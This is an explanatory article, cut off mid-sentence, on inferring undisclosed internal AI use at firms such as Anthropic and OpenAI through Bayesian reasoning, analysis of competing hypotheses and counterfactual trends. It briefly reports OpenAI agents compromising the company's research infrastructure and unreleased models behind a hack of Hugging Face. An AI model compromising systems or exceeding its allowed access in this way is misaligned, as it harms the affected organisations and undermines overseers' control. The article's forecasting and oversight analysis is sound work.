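# Inferring undisclosed advanced AI use inside a firm from indirect signals

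## Stating what is being inferred

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models in their work, often before anyone else can, and they largely decide how much of this use to make public. On a smaller scale, a bank or a software company may also hand far more of its work to AI than it has told its shareholders. Investors, regulators, competitors and forecasters have reasons to want to know how much a firm uses AI, but few of them ever get to look inside, so they have to infer it from indirect signals. For example, the firm's research may begin to come out faster, or the firm may make business decisions that are hard to explain or stop hiring for work it still has to do.

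Any of these signals can have an innocent cause, and most of the effort goes into telling the causes apart. That effort is wasted unless the forecaster first defines what they are trying to infer. "The firm is secretly using advanced AI" can mean several things, one of which has been true of the leading developers for years.

### What counts as undisclosed advanced use

Internal deployment is a firm's use of an AI model in its own work, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". That definition suits the study's subject, the governance of powerful models that may never leave the company, but it is too narrow for an outsider trying to work out what a firm is doing.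 A bank that runs most of its analysis through a model anyone can buy has no exclusive access, but it may still be hiding a great deal of AI use. And an outsider who sees a firm's research speed up cannot tell from that alone whether the firm is using a private model or using a public one unusually well.

Undisclosed advanced use is internal deployment whose capability or extent clearly exceeds what the firm has made public. What a firm has made public is easy to confuse with what it sells, but a developer that publicly describes a powerful unreleased model and how its staff use it has no undisclosed use. The definition requires a clear excess because every developer tests a model before release, and a few weeks of testing is not concealment in any useful sense. There is no natural line between testing and concealment, so a forecaster has to draw one beforehand, for instance by asking whether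 the firm has a model as far above its best announced one as that model was above its predecessor.

A related term, the internal-public gap, refers to the difference in capability, or the time lag, between a developer's best internal model and its best released one.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who suspects a firm of having secret AI may mean any of these:

- The firm uses a better model than it sells. In other words, there is an internal-public gap.
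- AI does a large share of the firm's research. Where the firm's research is itself about AI, this is automation of AI research, the use of AI to do parts of the work of building better AI.
- The firm's progress has sped up as a result. This is research acceleration, a rise in the rate of research progress above the rate expected without the AI use in question.

None of them implies another. A firm may have a better model and hardly use it, because the model costs too much to run or because the security team has restricted access to it. A firm may also automate half its research with a model that all its rivals can buy. Automating a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster, either. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of the time in a research project, and that AI does four-fifths of the coding instantly. The project now takes 76% of the time it took before,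 so it is about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented real example because it opened its internal data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the same year, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own benchmark index grew about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave the staff figures very little weight because they came from informal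 polls on the company's chat system and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the firm's. Even taken at face value, the staff estimate is compatible with the benchmark figure, since a twelvefold gain on half of the steps in a project, with none on the other half, makes the whole project about 1.85 times as fast.

Anthropic also told METR that its research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still the exception, so a doubling of the pace did not require AI to run the research by itself.

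The words "as a result" add a separate claim, that AI use caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power that goes into making a model) did not explain the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but warned that this number was very uncertain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and these improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, attributed this improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

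The two companies measured different things, and outsiders cannot fully check the data behind either explanation. But if both explanations are correct, a forecaster who saw faster progress at each company and inferred that AI was the main cause would have been right about Anthropic and wrong about OpenAI, even though both use AI heavily in their research.

### What is already known, and about whom

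Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, undoubtedly have an internal-public gap. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. One of its main findings was that these companies already use their own best models to help build better ones, and that their researchers often start using a new model before the public gets it. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

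The gap is also old. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in March 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). This delay does not show that GPT-4 did much useful work inside OpenAI in the meantime, since testing a model is different from doing research with it. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then withheld the model from general release.

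Anthropic's "Model 2" is a clearer case, because the company described both the model and its use. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, generating data, and tasks that a model carries out over many steps. It had no plans to release Model 2. The Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* includes a further statement from the company that this is routine, because it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it never means to sell. Anthropic was vaguer about the size of the capability gap. It reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from its earlier Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It was also less confident than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Since the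 developer has trouble measuring the gap, an outsider should not expect to estimate it precisely.

Model 2 is therefore an unreleased model in heavy internal use, but its existence has been disclosed since August. METR compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore underestimate how much a model is doing for a firm even after the firm has disclosed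 that the model exists.

Disclosures also go out of date quickly. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. An accurate public description of the best internal model in August could therefore be two models behind by the end of October, even if no one had decided to conceal anything. For a frontier developer, the open questions are how much better the internal model is, how many months ahead it is, and how much of the research it does.

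A trading house or an ordinary software firm usually sells no AI model, so "a better model than it sells" has to become "a better model than any it could openly buy". To have one, the firm would need either to train it, which takes specialists and computing power on a scale few such firms have, or to get private access from a frontier developer. Either would be surprising, so a forecaster should want much stronger evidence for it than for the claim that the firm uses openly sold models far more widely than it has disclosed. Such wide use can produce the same burst of output, and it still counts as undisclosed advanced use because the definition covers extent as well as capability.

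### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills (2026) makes the most dramatic recent claim about the internal-public gap in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. The article mixes several grades of evidence that need to be separated.

More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said both have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only and whether to train new ones at all.

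As Mills quotes them, spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the internal models are far ahead. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

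Mills also points to public events. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood unproved for more than 150 years, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models were behind the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. These events are enough to conclude, without anonymous sources, that the companies have strong models that customers cannot use. It is harder to say how much stronger these models are overall, since a model that excels at proofs may be only slightly better at running experiments or managing a codebase.

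Other sources support part of what the insiders told Axios. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 that the company had published with Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, this was because METR had included data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. At OpenAI, Pachocki's measurements include an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the graph as showing a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. It is safe to say that in the autumn of 2026 both companies had better models internally than they had released. The claim that these models were "far more powerful" rests on the unnamed sources, who did not quantify it. People alarmed enough to talk to a reporter are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the staff.

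### Reasons to keep quiet, and reasons not to

How readily one should suspect a firm of withholding something depends partly on what it would gain. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed and spoke to 25, of whom 11 were current or former employees of frontier companies. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of those expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company, the government or the version of the model. The study's summary gives a higher figure, 17 of the 25, for the looser claim that companies would *increasingly* reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

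The participants were a small group of volunteers making predictions, some recruited through one another and some because they had written about self-improving AI, so their reasons are more useful than their percentages. The most common reason, given in 12 transcripts, was competitive advantage, since a model that speeds up AI research would speed up a rival's research too. Scarce computing power came up in ten transcripts, because a company can't use the same compute both to serve customers and to run its own experiments. One participant estimated that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. The danger of capabilities spreading came up in six, for example through distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a better one. A developer can also distil its own best model, sell the cheap copy and keep the original. Stix and colleagues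 add that the advantage may compound, because the company furthest ahead in automating its research is best placed to extend its lead and so has the most to gain from releasing less.

Nearly all of these are reasons to withhold a *model*, whereas undisclosed advanced use involves withholding *information*, and a firm can have a motive for one without the other. A company short of computing power has a reason not to sell its best model but no reason to hide that it exists. Competitive advantage can also justify silence, though often only about the details. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redaction of the METR assessment on these grounds. He was willing to discuss the speed-up itself, but wrote that exactly what was driving it was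 commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

On the other side, money came up in ten transcripts. Frontier developers depend on investors' funds and have to show growing revenue. A startup founder in the study thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy because holding a model back is expensive when the company must raise another $20 billion every year. Government came up in seven transcripts, as it might step in if a company kept such a capability to itself. Participants also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

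Boasting deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a company can boast about a model without selling it. The mathematical results of 2026 are an example. Pachocki also published OpenAI's internal measurements, conceding that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, because he judged the case for shared safety measures to be more urgent. The existence of a strong internal model at a frontier developer is therefore likely to come out fairly soon, though the details of how much work it does will probably stay hidden for longer. A trading house has most of the same reasons for silence and few of the reasons for talking, since it has no model to advertise and a trading method soon stops making money once rivals copy it.

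### Why outsiders want to know

Drawing on the CSET workshop, Toner and colleagues warn that increasingly automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise". In the scenario that worried participants, AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside the companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate in the outside world and suddenly have a very large impact. The people nominally in charge understand less of the research as AI takes over more of it, and faster research gives governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Faster progress may also widen the internal-public gap, leaving outsiders to judge the risk by increasingly outdated models.

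Released models have already given an incomplete picture of a firm's progress, on a modest scale. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading failed only when METR added the unreleased models.

The workshop's participants agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and warranted preparation, but not that it was likely. Some expected rapid progress towards very high levels of automation, while others expected a plateau well short of that. Some observers regard AI in research as a tool much like the spreadsheet. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will necessarily settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They still want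 more data, because public knowledge about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on it. McCandlish, an insider, similarly acknowledged that most of the research happens within the frontier companies and that external observers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast it is going.

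## Weighing an indirect signal

Suppose a firm's research output doubles in a year. How much more strongly an outsider should then suspect undisclosed use of advanced AI depends on how plausible the suspicion was beforehand and on how much more often output doubles at firms with such AI than at firms without it. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

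The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The first fraction on the right comes from the prior probability, which the forecaster gave the hypothesis before considering the signal. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

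A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against secret AI use, however striking it looks. If nine in ten firms with secret AI boast of record productivity, and nine in ten firms without it do the same, the boast does not help distinguish between them. People miss this when they ask only whether they would expect the signal from a firm with secret AI.

The denominator of the ratio, P(E | not H), is harder to estimate than the numerator. It averages over every explanation for the signal other than undisclosed advanced use, giving more weight to the common ones. A forecaster who forgets a common explanation will set the denominator too low and overestimate the strength of the signal.

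### Explaining away

Rival explanations also affect one another. Confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke the others (Wellman and Henrion, *Explaining 'explaining away'*, 1993), so their probability falls. Pearl's standard work, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), has a section on this pattern, which is known as explaining away.

Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) give a farming example in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*. Whether a farmer used an efficient fertiliser in spring has nothing to do with the summer's weather. But once we know that the crop was extremely good, learning that the weather was wonderful makes it less likely that the farmer used the fertiliser, because the weather already accounts for the crop.

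For an outsider watching a firm, good management can play the part of the weather.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any signal, a forecaster gives a firm a 5% probability of undisclosed advanced AI use and a 20% probability of exceptional management, and treats the two as independent. Chance alone would double the firm's output with probability 0.02, advanced AI alone with probability 0.6, and exceptional management alone with probability 0.3.

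The forecaster still needs a rule for firms with more than one cause at work. The noisy-OR rule assumes that each cause independently has some probability of producing the effect, so the effect is absent only if every cause present fails to produce it. Chance counts as a cause that is always present. For a firm with both advanced AI and exceptional management, the probability of a doubling is therefore 1 − (0.98 × 0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.73. If the firm has only one of them, the other's factor drops out, so AI without exceptional management gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.4), or about 0.61.

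It helps to imagine 10,000 such firms and count them.

| Type of firm | Firms | Probability of doubling | Firms that double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI and exceptional management | 100 | 0.726 | 73 |
| Advanced AI only | 400 | 0.608 | 243 |
| Exceptional management only | 1,900 | 0.314 | 597 |
| Neither | 7,600 | 0.020 | 152 |

Of the 1,065 firms that double their output, 316 have advanced AI, so the doubling raises the probability that a firm has advanced AI from 5% to about 30%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Output doubles at 63% of the firms with advanced AI and 7.9% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 8, which turns prior odds of 1 to 19 into odds of about 8 to 19.

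If the forecaster then finds that the firm's management is exceptional, only the 670 doublings in the first and third rows are still relevant, and 73 of those firms have advanced AI. Good management is an innocent explanation for the doubling, so the probability that the firm has advanced AI drops to about 11%. That is still more than twice the original 5%, because even a well-run firm is more likely to double its output if it also has advanced AI.

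If management turns out to be nothing special, the second and fourth rows remain, and 243 of those 395 firms have advanced AI, so the probability rises to about 62%. A forecaster who had never considered management as an explanation, and had compared AI only with chance, would have reached 62% immediately after the doubling, instead of 30%.

The prior probability matters as much as the signal. With the same likelihood ratio of 8, a prior of 1% rises only to about 7%, while a prior of 50% rises to about 89%. A forecaster might start near 1% for a trading house with no known way of getting a private model, and near 50% for a frontier developer. The same burst of output should then leave the forecaster doubtful about the trading house and fairly sure about the developer.

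### When one cause makes another more likely

Wellman and Henrion point out that confirming one cause can also *raise* belief in another, so good management does not always count against the AI hypothesis. The direction depends on a property they call product synergy, which compares two products. The first is the probability of the effect when both causes are present times its probability when neither is. The second is the probability of the effect with only one cause present times its probability with only the other. If the first product is smaller, the causes compete, and confirming one lowers belief in the other. In the worked example, the first product is about 0.015 and the second about 0.19, so the causes compete strongly.

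Suppose instead that advanced AI does little for a firm unless good managers reorganise the work around it. Say output doubles with probability 0.6 when a firm has both, 0.05 with AI alone, 0.03 with good management alone and 0.02 with neither. Seeing output double then raises the probability of advanced AI use from 5% to about 28%, much as before. But learning that the firm's management is exceptional now raises that probability further, to about 51%, while learning that it is ordinary lowers it to about 12%. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about a firm can therefore draw opposite conclusions from its excellent management if one thinks AI replaces good management and the other thinks AI depends on it.

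An unknown third cause can also change how evidence for one cause affects the probability of another. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely if a third is known to be present or known to be absent, but more likely if the third's state is unknown. They prove that this reversal cannot happen under the noisy-OR rule. This makes the rule convenient, but it is also a reason to use the rule only where the causes act separately.

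### Explaining away and making excuses

Someone who attributes an awkward doubling to good management may be reasoning properly or merely protecting an opinion. In the worked example, the forecaster had assigned a probability to exceptional management before the doubling and then checked that explanation against other information about the firm. After the doubling, the check had a 63% chance of lowering the probability of the AI hypothesis to 11% and a 37% chance of raising it to 62%, which average out to the forecaster's starting 30%. A person making excuses brings up management only because the result was unwelcome, and has no finding in mind that would have counted against them.

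Toner and colleagues found that the fast-progress and slow-progress camps at the CSET workshop each relied on assumptions that let them explain contrary evidence as a temporary departure from the course they expected.

For instance, the frontier models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A participant who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence. One who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software tools and would soon catch up once they had them. Likewise, when those who expected fast progress pointed to the growing share of research tasks that AI could do, those who expected slow progress could answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so progress on them led only to the next obstacle.

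Either reply could be correct, but it is a problem if a view has a reply for every outcome. If fast and slow progress are each about as probable on that view as on the opposing one, the likelihood ratio stays near 1 whatever happens, and events can't support the view. Each of these replies does imply a prediction, though. "It is only the tools" implies that performance will jump once the tools improve, and a forecaster can ask the reply's defender by how much and by what date.

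Anyone watching a single firm can make the same mistake. Someone who believes the firm is secretly using advanced AI can attribute a slow year to concealment, while a sceptic can attribute a fast year to talent. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down, before they look at the evidence, how probable each explanation makes each possible finding. After output doubles at the firm in the worked example, the forecaster might write the following, again with invented figures.

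| Possible finding | AI only | Management only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive credits the staff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output stays high for a second year | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Teams under different managers speed up in the same quarter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The chief executive's praise would not help. A second good year would make luck much less likely but would barely help distinguish AI from management, and it would raise the probability of the AI hypothesis only from 30% to 34%. The third finding, simultaneous speed-ups, would be the most useful to look for. Finding them would raise the probability to about 70%, and looking properly without finding them would lower it to about 19%. Writing these figures down beforehand keeps the forecaster from deciding afterwards that simultaneous speed-ups were never to be expected.

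### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a procedure for making such comparisons, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts pick the answer they already suspect, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and stop, without noticing that most of that evidence fits other answers equally well.

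Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the method into eight steps. The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. These go into a matrix, with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. The analyst works across one row at a time, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. They then reconsider the list of hypotheses and discard evidence that fits them all equally well.

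The analyst reads down the columns only after this, judging each hypothesis as a whole and trying to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. The analyst then checks how far this conclusion depends on a few critical items of evidence, reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future events that would show that the assessment is going wrong.

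Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" when it separates hypotheses. In his example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Similarly, a doubling of output shows that something has changed at the firm but is much weaker evidence of what changed.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves out prior probabilities. An analyst using plain ratings would mark a doubling of output as "consistent" with both advanced AI and exceptional management. Those ratings omit that a doubling is about twice as probable under advanced AI as under exceptional management, and that exceptional management was four times as common to begin with. Heuer allows analysts to put probabilities in the cells instead of pluses and minuses, but the priors are still missing.

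"Consistent" is vague. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, while another takes it to mean the reverse. In the worked example, these are 63% and 30%, respectively. They also describe an experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Someone following a firm could easily make the same mistake with five news stories that all come from one leak. Signals that overlap only partly need even more care to combine.

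ACH also works best when the hypotheses exclude one another, and its users usually assume that they do. A firm can have both advanced AI and good management, so the table of predictions needs a column for "both".

### Does the method improve judgement?

In January 2000, Robert Folker of the US Air Force published a comparison of ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH offered a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later experiments have produced much less favorable results.

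The most informative study is a randomised trial by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They took 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, had half of them taught this method (ACH), and asked everyone to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts were given 12 facts about the man, how common each characteristic was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. Under Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%, although it made up only 30% of the population and another tribe made up 45%.

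Of the analysts using ACH, 36% picked the right tribe, against 33% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Training did change how the analysts worked. Four-fifths of the ACH group took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was, against about a third of the untrained group. Fifteen of the 25 ACH analysts tested how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with only one untrained analyst. But just 12% of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained analysts. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts also reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

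Only five of them relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as their training required, so the trial is a better test of how analysts use ACH than of the method Heuer designed. Because the trial also gave them the four hypotheses, it cannot show whether ACH helps people think of rival explanations, which is often the hard part of judging a firm.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the same analysts' probabilities. According to Karvetski and Mandel's later summary, the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel then ran another experiment with vaguer evidence, to address the possible objection that real intelligence work never comes with exact percentages. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using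 informants of varying reliability and words such as "likely". The ACH group again did no better than people with no technique on several tests of whether their probabilities made sense together.

Counting cases, as in the table of 10,000 firms, has a better record. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which Mandel asked analysts to give probabilities for two alternatives and then choose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with diagrams that split a population into groups, 83% did. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but it suggests keeping Heuer's list of rival hypotheses and his practice of working across the rows, while starting from a prior and filling the cells with probabilities.

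### When a missing signal is evidence

The same arithmetic applies when the signal is absent. If the firm in the worked example does not double its output, the likelihood ratio is the probability of no doubling with advanced AI, 0.37, divided by the probability without it, 0.92, which is about 0.4. This lowers the probability that the firm is using advanced AI from 5% to about 2%. The absence of a doubling is weaker evidence than a doubling would have been, because it divides the odds by 2.5, whereas a doubling would have multiplied them by 8.

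Druzdzel and Henrion show that under the noisy-OR rule, causes remain independent when the effect is known to be absent, so explaining away also stops. If there was no doubling, the forecaster learns nothing more about the firm's AI from finding out that it has brilliant managers.

This assumes the forecaster would have noticed a doubling. Suppose the firm is a trading house that publishes so little that outsiders would detect only one doubling in ten. The probability of seeing nothing is then about 94% with advanced AI and 99% without it, so seeing nothing lowers the forecaster's estimate only from 5% to 4.7%. In his chapter on ACH, Heuer recommends asking whether expected evidence is missing because the event did not happen, because it would not normally be visible, because someone is concealing it, or because nobody has looked. Finding nothing is strong evidence only when the signal was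 likely to be visible and someone searched for it properly.

Timing can produce the same problem. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI took over research quickly, a company might sideline its human researchers before its hiring and firing changed, so an unchanged payroll would be weak evidence against rapid automation. Similarly, they note that if no bottlenecks in AI progress have appeared, there may be none, or they may not have started to slow progress yet.

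Heuer applies this reasoning to deception. He argues that an analyst should not rule it out merely because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. But the lack of signs does not prove secrecy either. If a leak about a powerful internal model would raise the probability that the firm has one, the absence of a leak must lower it, even if only slightly.

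## Testing whether a firm's research has sped up

Real firms don't publish a single figure for their research output, so a doubling would be harder to see than it was for the invented firm in the worked example. An outsider has to choose something to measure, estimate how much it would have grown without advanced AI, and check whether actual growth exceeds that estimate by more than the usual variation.

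### What outsiders can measure

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect. If a developer goes from shipping a new model every six months to every two, something has probably changed, but not necessarily the speed of its research. The firm decides what counts as a release, and it can split one advance into several products or hold a finished model back. Releases can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to the speed of research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

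Benchmark scores measure how good the models are rather than how many there are. But a benchmark stops measuring progress once models get nearly every question right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its tests on unsolved problems because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

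A higher score may also mean only that the firm spent more on computing power. Measures of compute efficiency try to separate the two. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a quantity called effective compute. Its growth between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up compute to match the newer model with the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. It has two components:

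growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If a developer uses twice the compute, and its new algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. An outsider who knows how much physical compute has grown can divide the growth in effective compute by that amount to find how much the algorithms have improved.

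Because this growth compounds, doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly factor. A firm whose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year would have to reach a hundredfold a year. METR asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the eight experts and 8% among the ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

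Outsiders struggle to use this measure because developers often keep their training compute private and it is hard to decide when two very different models perform equally well. Earlier research mostly compared how well models predicted text, but this misses improvements that developers make after pretraining. The forecasters in METR's survey thought those improvements were the most likely to accelerate rapidly. A measure of pretraining alone, such as the one Pachocki published for OpenAI, could therefore miss much of a speed-up.

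Papers and patents are weaker evidence. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, which is too late to detect a recent change. Papers appear sooner, but firms choose which ones to publish, and AI can now write them in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from one unreleased model. Anyone counting papers would have recorded a large increase in research output, although OpenAI said most of the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

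Outsiders can also look for results that no public model could produce, such as a proof of a famous open problem. The firm must have had a capable enough model by the time it announced such a result, but the result doesn't show how fast the firm's research is moving.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Most require a company's cooperation, but the paper suggests that third parties could start with two from public sources: how many researchers a firm employs and how it divides its compute between uses. Headcount is especially useful here because a firm that doubles its research staff may double its output without any help from AI. The paper also recommends combining metrics, since none tracks automation perfectly. For an outsider, the best combinations use measures that go wrong for different reasons.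 A delayed release, for instance, affects both release dates and public benchmark scores, but not headcount.

### Building a counterfactual trend

A counterfactual trend is an estimate of what a firm's output would have been without the suspected cause. The simplest version extends the trend in the firm's own past results. The forecaster picks a measure and a date when the advanced AI use might have begun, fits a line to the results before that date, and compares the later results with the line. They should choose the date from other evidence, such as a report that a new model had finished training. If they instead pick the point where the results turn upward, they will find an acceleration in almost any uneven series.

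A firm's earlier research, the baseline for measuring a speed-up, was seldom done without AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became about 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, but a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that Chan and colleagues cite found that 47% of developers already used AI tools every day. The estimate therefore compares heavy AI use with lighter AI use, and the speed-up over a firm with no AI may be larger.

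Comparing the firm with its peers controls for causes that affect the whole industry, such as cheaper chips, newly published methods and AI tools that anyone can buy. Suppose a firm's models gained 10 points on some index in the year before the suspected date and 18 in the year after, while its peers' models gained 10 and then 14. The firm progressed 1.8 times as fast as before, but its peers progressed 1.4 times as fast, so the firm was only about 1.3 times as fast as its peers' progress would lead us to expect.

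Whether to subtract rivals' progress from the firm's depends on whether those rivals are likely to be using private models too. A trading house's rivals probably have none, so the comparison isolates what is unusual about that firm. A frontier developer's rivals may all be using unreleased models in the same way, and subtracting their progress would then hide a speedup shared across the industry. For frontier developers, it is better to calculate the figure both with and without the subtraction and treat a large difference between the two as a finding in itself.

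The forecaster can also apply the same calculation to other firms and earlier years, where there is no reason to suspect advanced AI. If 3 out of 20 such comparisons show a jump as large as the suspected one, the false-alarm rate is about 15%, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the forecaster thinks 60% of firms with undisclosed advanced use would show such a jump, the likelihood ratio is 4. There are only a few frontier developers to compare, though, so the false-alarm rate for them will be a rough estimate.

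Research that depends on a particular model should slow when the firm restricts that model, but this is difficult to use as a test because the firm's total compute use may barely change. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the share of its graphics processors (GPUs) allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. Someone monitoring only OpenAI's total compute use for reinforcement learning would have seen little change.

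### Why heavy AI use may barely show

Even a perfect counterfactual trend may reveal little, because speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe parallel computing, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

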